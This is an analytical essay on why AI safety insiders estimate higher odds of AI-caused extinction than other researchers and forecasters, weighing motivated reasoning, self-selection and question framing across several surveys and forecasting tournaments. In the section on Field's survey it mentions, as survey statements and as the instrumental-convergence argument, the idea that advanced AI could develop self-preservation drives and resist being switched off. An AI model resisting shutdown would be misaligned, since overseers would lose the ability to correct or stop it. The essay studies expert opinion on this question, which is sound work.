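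Ahmed is not a neutral observer. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, she said that institutions had quickly fallen "for this hype" and complained that the community's members post research on forums without peer review. Her own study appeared in a special issue whose editors told Hendrix that they gathered papers about power that had been hard to publish and had the contributors review each other's work. Both arrangements leave out reviewers who would be glad to find a mistake, though that doesn't make the research wrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar point about the whole field, which has escaped academia's problems by building its own intellectual ecosystem but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

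One defence is that this community trains its members to catch their own biases, for example in workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). According to a commenter on Zhang's critique, CFAR taught people to reason with Bayes' rule in 2012, saw little effect, and later dropped much of that curriculum. The commenter said participants became more rational about flossing but rarely noticed how little they achieved by arguing with strangers online, because noticing would have meant asking embarrassing questions about their own motives. This is an anecdote, and another commenter asked whether the teaching material had been the problem. But in this account CFAR also admitted that its programme wasn't working, which motivated reasoning is supposed to make difficult.

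### Accusations from critics and politicians

Some outside critics say little about motives. In the blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad examines longtermist arguments about climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, and argues that the evidence is too thin to support the estimates. If Thorstad is right, the errors run in one direction, as we would expect from motivated reasoning. But the series focuses on exaggerated risks, so it was unlikely to include many underestimates.

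Other critics base their whole accusation on motives. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026), who comes from a very different political tradition, also suspects that respectable ideas are serving corporate interests.

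A company that would profit from strict rules has a reason to overstate the danger, and people should discount its warnings for that reason. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about AI years before Anthropic existed, so its commercial interests can't explain where the high estimates came from. At most, those interests help keep the estimates in circulation. The accusers have interests too, since a government that wants its country's AI industry to grow quickly would find it convenient if the warnings were insincere.

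### Motives to play the danger down

Most people would rather not believe that they and their children may die in a catastrophe, and researchers who report very high probabilities risk looking like cranks. These pressures lower everybody's estimates, including longtermists' own.

Some people inside the community also have a financial incentive to play down the risk. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, also invested. An AI company's shareholders gain if customers and governments think the risk is manageable. So do employees who hold shares and plan to give some of the proceeds to EA causes, and charities that hope to receive those donations. Such charities have an obvious reason to think the danger is serious, but also a reason not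 to conclude that the company should stop.

These people's interests can push their risk estimates both up and down. A safety researcher at an AI company would find it hard to justify working there if the risk were 90%, and hard to justify the safety work if it were 0.1%. Like the wish to be useful, this favours an estimate somewhere in the middle. A critic who mentions only grants, or only shares, will get the direction of the bias wrong for many people.

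Sceptics without a stake have little motive to develop their objections, and this may also affect the tone of published criticism. In *Motivation gaps*, titotal, himself sceptical about AI risk, concedes that much criticism of EA is hostile or lazy and very unlikely to convince a believer. He attributes this to motivation. People who loathe the movement may enjoy attacking it, so they may write more of the criticism than people who merely find the case for AI risk weak.

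### Telling motive from honest error

Psychologists had trouble demonstrating motivated reasoning long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s said they could explain every experiment that supposedly showed it without mentioning motives. People might have drawn flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Some theorists decided that such experiments could never settle whether motives were involved.

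The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence about longtermists. Someone who honestly puts the risk at 20% will check a reassuring paper more carefully than an alarming one, just as a physicist checks a perpetual motion machine more carefully than an ordinary engine. Someone who needs the risk to be high will do the same. Even Zhang's test can't distinguish the two people, because sincere people who share a mistaken assumption will also err in one direction.

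To isolate motive, researchers would need cases where people's stakes changed but their information didn't. The collapse of FTX came close, because the Future Fund's grantees lost their backer for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. If funding had been inflating their estimates of AI risk, those estimates should have fallen relative to those of similar researchers with other funders. The comparison group would be essential because ChatGPT came out in the same month and gave everybody new information. Nobody seems to have collected these estimates. Even if someone had, many of the grantees probably hoped for money from another longtermist funder, so their motives may not have changed much.

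Training programmes could run a cleaner test. Transformer reports steep competition for places, so a programme will often have to choose between applicants it rates about equally. It could ask all applicants for their risk estimates, choose among the borderline cases by lottery, and ask again two years later. If estimates rose more among those the lottery admitted than among those it rejected, the cause could be what they had learned, the people they had met or the careers they had begun. Sending the rejected group the same course materials would help to rule out learning as the cause.

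Another approach is to strengthen people's wish to be accurate and see whether their answers change. In several experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments anchored less on the first number they saw and relied less on stereotypes. But in some of these studies, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence, and most AI forecasters saw the main arguments years ago.

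Wanting to be accurate did not reduce some biases, and it made one kind of error worse. Kunda thought the desire for accuracy helped only when people already had a better way of reasoning and recognised that it was better. Forecasters have established methods for some questions about AI, such as extending a trend in test scores. Nobody has an established method for estimating the chance that AI ends humanity, so a forecaster who sincerely wants to be accurate may still not know what to do differently.

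## Surveys: how estimates vary with background

People who work on AI risk for a living give much higher estimates of it than AI researchers in general do. To explain this gap, it helps to look at its size and shape and at the exact question each group answered, because the gap's existence alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

### Insiders and other AI researchers

The usual source for AI researchers' forecasts is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research organisation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 wave, which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts ran another wave in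 2024, but Katja Grace, who leads the series, still described the results as "coming soon" in the organisation's October 2025 *FAQ*.

The 2023 wave remains the standard baseline. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and compared their answers with the 2023 results. Kauk warns that the models probably reproduce published expert polls, so a chatbot's estimate may not be independent of them.

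The newest figures for insiders come from the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, taken around an event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In two older surveys, Rob Bensinger of MIRI polled people working on long-term AI risk (*Existential risk from AI survey results*), and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett polled safety and governance researchers (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the opinions of an audience at Harvard before the event began.

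| Who answered | When | Event and end date | Response | Median | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity before 2100 | 59 attendees who agreed to publication | 25% | Mean 34%; middle half 14–50%; range 5–95% | Survey of AI safety leaders |
| Harvard event audience | Published 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI advances "unimpeded"; no end date | Volunteers | 40–60% | Mean 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
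| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no end date | 15% of about 20,000; 1,321 saw this version | 5% | Mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers (history) | 2022 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction; no end date | 17%; 738 people | 5% | 48% gave at least 10% | AI Impacts |
| People working on long-term AI risk (history) | May 2021 | Future drastically worse than it could have been because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended; no end date | 38% of about 117 | 30% | Mean about 40%; answers from 2% to 96% | *Existential risk from AI survey results* |
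| AI safety and governance researchers (history) | August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 56% of 135 | 10% | Mean 23% | Clarke and colleagues |

Not one of the 59 leaders gave less than 5%, which is the median for AI researchers. That fits the earlier model in which only people above 5% join, and we can roughly check the model against the survey. Suppose AI researchers' log-odds follow a bell curve with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.4. The curve then has a mean of about 16% and puts 38% of people at 10% or more, both close to the 2023 results. Now keep only the people above 5%:

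| | Median | Mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers above 5% (calculated) | 21% | 31% | 10–46% |
| AI safety leaders (survey) | 25% | 34% | 14–50% |

Selecting only people who put the risk at 5% or higher would nearly reproduce the leaders' answers, even if learning, deference and concern about salary had no effect on their estimates. If the leaders had instead started with the same distribution of estimates as other AI researchers and all raised their odds by the same factor, about a fifth of them would still be below 5%.

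The match is closer than we should expect. The surveys were more than two years apart, only one question had an end date, and most AI researchers with estimates above 5% have not gone into AI safety, so factors other than their estimates must influence who does. Deference could also have removed the low answers by making people's estimates more alike. But a fivefold gap between insiders and other AI researchers can, by itself, be explained without deference or motivated reasoning.

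The Harvard audience is a similar case. Its median was about ten times the AI researchers', although its members had come to a public event and their jobs didn't depend on the answer. The changed wording and the date may explain some of the difference, but self-selection probably explains a lot of it.

Open Philanthropy's grants can't have created the gap between specialists and other researchers, because the gap existed before it began building up the field in 2015. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed about 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. The grants could have widened the gap later, but the 2026 ratio of five to one is hard to compare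 with the earlier three to one because the questions differ.

### What the older insider surveys add

Bensinger sent his survey to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts to share it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. He first asked how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The median answer to his second question, the one in the table, was 30%.

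Only 27 of the 44 respondents named an employer. Five worked at MIRI and none at DeepMind. Bensinger coloured his chart by employer but gave no averages, and the groups are too small for an average to mean much. His notes on overlapping points identify five people at FHI who answered the second question with about 10–15%, and a sixth who said 40%. So even colleagues at one longtermist institute differed by a factor of three or four.

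In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. On the survey's first question, which was similar, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from these organisations (58%) gave a probability above 10%. They included 10 of the 15 technical researchers but only one of the four who worked solely on strategy. Bensinger thought opinion had partly shifted since 2017, but he also saw the result as a reason to doubt his original claim.

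If members generally overestimate how worried their colleagues are, people who defer to the community will give higher estimates than they would if they had seen the real answers. One man's wrong guess is weak evidence that members generally do this. Asking the next group of respondents to predict the median as well as give their own estimate would be an easy way to find out.

The two older surveys also gave different estimates. Clarke and colleagues asked about any existential catastrophe from AI, while Bensinger asked only about certain causes, so their median should have been higher than his. It was 10%, while his medians were 20% and 30%. Both surveys went to some of the same organisations, only nine months apart.

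The most likely reason is Bensinger's phrase "drastically less than it could have been", which arguably covers a pleasant future that falls far short of an even better one. One respondent who answered 20% said the figure would be lower if the question meant only that we destroy the world. Another answered 50% to the second question but said the figure would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. People with lower estimates may also have been less likely to reply to Bensinger, who got answers from 38% of recipients, compared with 56% for Clarke. Together, differences in wording and in who replied moved insiders' median by a factor of two or three, as much as many critics would attribute to bias.

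None of these surveys separates its estimates by whether respondents belong to EA, though the 2022 forecasting tournament collected information on EA involvement. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Comparing the two groups therefore also means comparing people with more and fewer ties to EA.

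### Is the 5% itself inflated?

People often cite the AI Impacts median as evidence that concern about AI risk isn't confined to longtermists. Critics reply that longtermists helped produce it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers suspect this influenced the questions.

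Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to paying respondents $50 each so that fewer decline, and it would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. She also points out that she has written a long piece on the counterarguments to AI risk. Her reply is good against the suggestion that she tilts results for donors, but weaker against the milder suggestion that donors who care about extinction pay for surveys that ask about it, though that affects which estimates exist more than how high they are.

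Objections to the questions' framing are more serious. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone.

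Grace's team tested for framing effects by randomly giving respondents different versions of the question. Half got the broad question in the table. The rest got either the same question limited to the next 100 years or one about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, respectively. Grace reads this as a sign that the result is robust, and it does show that no single phrase produced the 5%. But the 10% went to the question about loss of control, which describes a narrower event than the broad question and so can't be more probable. Answers cluster on round numbers, so the underlying difference may be small. Still, most respondents probably hadn't worked out a probability before the survey.

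The third dispute is over who answered. At a 15% response rate, the people who replied could in principle be quite unlike the rest. If researchers who would say 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up half of the respondents but only a third of the field. Grace gives several reasons to think that nothing so large happened:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
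- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the word "extinction".
- Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This is a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety specialists, who probably do reply more often.
- People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and gave higher estimates, so their absence pulled the median down. Women also replied less often, and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions.

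Her best evidence is the group who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", whose median was also 5%. People who have given AI so little thought are unlikely to have answered a long survey because they fear it, so worried respondents probably don't explain the headline figure.

This is a convincing defence against the charge of bias. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the median doesn't reflect much expertise. It shows that AI researchers don't regard catastrophe as absurd, which is how AI Impacts recommends using it, but it is weak support for 5% over 1% or 15%.

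A rival survey seems at first to contradict it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk and another 4% alignment and control, while malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%. They present these results as a corrective to the emphasis on extinction, and criticise AI Impacts for treating respondents as though they had privileged knowledge of the future.

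The two results are compatible. Somebody who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and will certainly help fraudsters may well name fraud rather than extinction. The newer survey also has no advantage in who replied. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, out of 99,516 invitations. The final analysis includes 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, which is the figure Grace quotes against it.

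O'Donovan and colleagues report one difference by background. Of the researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of those who didn't. Few researchers put extinction first, even among those who expect AGI, so something more than a belief that AI will become very capable must lead AI safety specialists to do so.

### Field: do the unworried know less?

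Insiders often say that outsiders would worry more if they knew the arguments. Field (2025) set out to test a similar claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Despite the title, the results show how strongly respondents agreed with statements about AI, not what probabilities they assigned.

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10%. Most of the people emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also emailed around 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, an AI safety research programme that also funded the study. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% worked on AI safety and 8% did something else.

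Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously.

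| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

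The groups differed widely on whether the risks are overstated, but only slightly on whether AI will try to preserve itself. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract says only 21% "had heard of" it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of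 the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That could be true, since someone who has never heard the argument that a machine might resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal while off, may change their mind on hearing it. But the correlation would look the same if worry came first. People who already find AI frightening have a reason to read about it and will learn terms like "instrumental convergence" along the way, while people who think the subject is science fiction have little reason to learn them.

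A third possibility is that the correlation comes mostly from mixing two groups, safety researchers and everyone else. Suppose that knowing the term made no difference within either group, but that safety researchers knew it better by two points on Field's five-point scale. If everyone else's knowledge had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the pooled correlation would be about −0.18. The safety researchers, who were one respondent in eleven, could therefore account for most of the −0.23.

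The correlation of −0.23 is small in any case, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Knowing the term was almost unrelated to thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe (0.09). Knowledge of Markov random fields, a statistical tool from ordinary machine learning, had a correlation of 0.28 with the opinion that AGI is too far away to worry about, but this doesn't show that AGI is distant. People who have read a lot in one tradition tend to share its outlook, whether they are engineers or safety researchers.

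A vocabulary test can also miss people who understand the idea. In the sample, 63% didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with one of its main predictions, that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation.

Separating the explanations requires changing what people know and measuring whether their concern changes too. Field tried this on a small scale by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained by that stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for a year of study. The result does count against the idea that one good article would persuade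 sceptics.

### Percentages and odds

Everyone in the table of surveys answered with a percentage, and that format may have affected the answers more than anything else. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey with people from the same sample, the institute first listed ten events of known probability, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million. The AI figure was 600,000 times lower than in the earlier survey.

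The lower figure is not the public's true opinion either. It implies that extinction from AI this century is a third as likely as a given baby becoming president, which few people would defend if somebody pointed it out. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and took a cue from the question. A request for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning and presidents suggests a tiny one.

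The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a cheap experiment, worth running, that would separate the two effects. Some people would see rare events written as percentages, and others would see common events written as odds, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

The effect on specialists could be much smaller. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought that experts already had views on the subject and that superforecasters were used to handling probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, their medians of 0.38% and 3% would become about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, eliminating the gap between them.

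Grace doubts that the AI Impacts figure has this problem. She argues that respondents who meant one in a million but felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many people answered 10% or more, and that those who have thought hardest about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. Her argument works against rounding, but less well against the possibility that people with no settled view made up a number to suit the scale, as the college graduates seem to have done. If asking for odds lowered AI researchers' estimates by even half as many orders of magnitude as it lowered the public's, the 5% would become roughly 1 in 15,000.

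A survey estimate therefore depends on both who was asked and how they were asked, so it is a mistake to multiply it by the value of the future as if it measured the risk itself. Comparing groups that answered the same question is safer if the question's format affects them equally, but it may not.

If asking for percentages inflates answers, it inflates everyone's, not only longtermists'. That includes the outsiders' 5%, which makes the insiders' estimates look less unusual. Ord used odds for every risk on his list, including much smaller ones, and still put AI at 1 in 10. People who have held an estimate for years probably won't change it because a form asks for odds. This makes their answers more stable, but the same would be true if they had copied the estimate from a colleague.

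### A worried public

By autumn 2026, worry about AI had spread far beyond EA. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. In one, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Recruitment into a small movement can't explain an opinion held by most of a country, and most of these people have no grant or career at stake. But their opinion isn't independent evidence, because few have examined the arguments and many will have heard the warnings from journalists who heard them from AI safety researchers or AI companies. The polls suggest that a longtermist who fears AI no longer holds an eccentric opinion, which should make it easier to admit to a high estimate and perhaps harder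 to admit to a low one.

Surveys of public concern about AI risk can't show whether the public shares longtermists' probability estimates. A person who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone they know will die can reasonably be very concerned, and so can a person who thinks the chance is 1 in 2. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

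## Tournaments that made insiders and outsiders argue

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether people could change each other's minds, which surveys don't measure. The tournament brought together superforecasters and people who study threats to humanity, and rewarded them for persuading each other. The AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 come from this tournament. In spring 2023, the institute ran a smaller and more intensive debate between people who disagreed strongly about AI.

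### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the numbers. Only some of the experts specialised in AI. Others studied nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate or existential risk in general.

Participants forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They wrote down their reasons throughout, and the institute gave prizes for reasons that helped other people forecast better.

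Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so for dates after 2030 the institute used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer these predictions were. If you expect the others to be careful, a good way to predict them is to work out the right answer and assume they will find it too. But if you think they all share a mistake, you score best by predicting that mistake. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards accuracy about AI only indirectly.

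The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Median forecast | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
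| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 (all experts) | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 (all experts) | 20% | 9% | 2 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's figures in four months of argument.

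The table doesn't show which group is right. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they "might both be wrong". The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and the AI experts had no comparable record on any horizon. The tournament's shorter-term questions don't settle the matter either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025.

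### How much of the gap is about timing?

Forecasting ended on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. At the time, many superforecasters doubted that AI would become very powerful this century. In a closing survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070.

| Extinction risk, among people who answered the closing survey | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
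|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts narrows a little if we assume AGI is developed, and a lot if we extend the forecast period by a century. A good part of the disagreement was therefore about when the danger would come. Only about 20 AI experts answered, though, so their medians could easily have been different.

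The superforecasters' answers also imply at most about a 23% chance of AGI by 2070, since they put the extinction risk at 1% if AGI arrives by then and only 0.225% overall. This calculation treats the medians as one person's views, which is only roughly right. AI has advanced so much since 2022 that few forecasters would now give such a low chance of AGI. Someone who kept the superforecasters' view of the danger but thought AGI by 2070 was nearly certain would put the extinction risk at about 1%. The 0.38% is therefore a poor guide to what a sceptic about the danger should say today.

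### Higher on AI, or higher on everything?

If a commitment to AI work inflates forecasts, the gap between experts and superforecasters should be unusually large for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But any disagreement about a small risk looks small in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the gap was nearly the same for both risks. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war.

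The nuclear specialists had no AI grants to protect or AI safety community to please, so whatever raised their estimates may also have raised the AI experts'. Perhaps specialists in any danger know things that generalists don't. Or perhaps most people who study a way the world could end already feared it, in which case selection affects every such field, not just AI.

Both ratios may also be large because of the superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters in geopolitical forecasting tournaments in the early 2010s, ranked people mostly on questions about the coming months. Dramatic events usually don't happen in that time, so people who bet on the status quo do well. The rankings therefore favored a habit that works on short-term questions, and nobody knows how well it works on questions about 2100.

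The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for other threats. General pessimism can explain this pattern, as can a willingness to give extreme events a few per cent, but knowledge of AI can't explain why somebody expects more deaths from pathogens. The pattern counts against the idea that members of longtermist communities exaggerate AI risk and play down the risks that compete with it for funding. It also means that part of an AI expert's 3% estimate probably comes from a temperament they would bring to any question about the end of the world.

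The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI was about six times the superforecasters', but their estimate for all causes together was only about twice as high. General pessimism can't easily explain that difference, so some of the disagreement must be about AI itself.

### How many of the experts were effective altruists?

Ties to EA could produce a gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts even if expertise had no effect, since 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. The headline medians combine attendees and non-attendees, but we can calculate how large an effect attendance would need to have to explain the gap.

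Suppose that attendance raised forecasts thirtyfold and expertise had no effect. In both groups, the median attendee gives 10% and the median non-attendee gives 0.3%. Log-odds vary around these medians with a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example of who joins.

1. In a group with 9% attendees, the overall median is 0.38%, exactly what the superforecasters said.
2. In a group with 42% attendees, the overall median is 1.2%.

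The AI experts' actual forecast was 3%. Even if attendees were thirty times as worried as everybody else, their presence would explain only a little more than half of the gap on the log-odds scale. This calculation could understate the effect, because the 42% covers every kind of expert and the share among AI experts may have been higher. It could also overstate it, because attending one meetup doesn't make someone a committed longtermist.

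Community estimates could also have reached participants through the tournament's own documents. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them 5%. The list included Ord's 1 in 10 and a forecast from Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's figures as the highest respectable estimates and had been reluctant to exceed them. If so, the list lowered some estimates. It probably raised the estimates of people who would otherwise have said one in a million. But both groups read the same list, so it explains the gap only if the experts gave it more weight. They might have, since many of the figures came from people they knew.

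Many experts also dropped out before the end. If unworried experts were more likely to leave, perhaps because they thought the exercise far-fetched, the remaining experts' median risk forecast would be too high. But worried experts might equally have left because they had more urgent work.

### People who predicted the others well

Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this score had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put extinction by 2050 at 0.08%, compared with 1.1% for all the experts, and catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12%.

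These lower figures deserve extra weight if people who are good at predicting other people are also good at predicting events. The institute has some evidence of this link over short periods, but none for forecasts about 2100.

High scores may also partly reflect being a superforecaster or happening to share superforecasters' views. People tend to assume that others think as they do. If two people know nothing about superforecasters, one who says 0.1% may guess that superforecasters say 0.2%, while one who says 20% may guess 5%. The first guess is much closer to the superforecasters' actual 0.38%. Superforecasters are also a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. They outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

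Karger and colleagues also found that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Bensinger's wrong guess about his fellow safety researchers was the same mistake, but made by one person rather than a group.

Such a mistake could noticeably raise the estimates of people who defer. Suppose a newcomer's independent impression is 3% and informed opinion is also 3%, but the newcomer believes informed opinion is 10%. If they average their own 3% with that 10% in log-odds, they end up at about 5.5% instead of 3%, even though everybody has reported honestly.

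Karger and colleagues also noticed that the most worried participants gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They argue that careful Bayesians should have changed each other's forecasts over four months. They think the pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when no result will show that they were wrong.

This finding comes closest of any in the tournament to supporting the charge of motivated reasoning, but the theory of AI risk predicts the same pattern. According to the theory, machines become dangerous once they can outmanoeuvre people, so someone who believed it in 2022 had no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. The finding would be stronger evidence of motivated reasoning if the worried participants had made extreme forecasts for 2100 on subjects where their theory gave them no reason to. The participants'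 failure to persuade each other is also less puzzling if they disagreed about which kinds of argument deserve weight, since four months of further argument wouldn't resolve that.

Participants weren't sure how well they had argued. Some complained that teammates hardly took part, and one recalled a teammate who said extinction could happen only if God decided to end the world. The discussions also had to cover 59 questions. Critics of the tournament could reasonably say that the sceptics had never properly considered the case for AI risk.

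### Eleven against eleven

The institute designed its next study partly to answer that criticism. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The collaboration ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The institute expected the 11 members of the concerned group to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then looking more widely among AI safety researchers, generalist researchers and the EA community.

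The institute chose participants for their opinions, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart insiders and outsiders are in general. Readers can't infer the cause of the gap either, because everyone arrived with a settled view. Some of the concerned group had presumably formed theirs through the channels that critics suspect of inflating forecasts.

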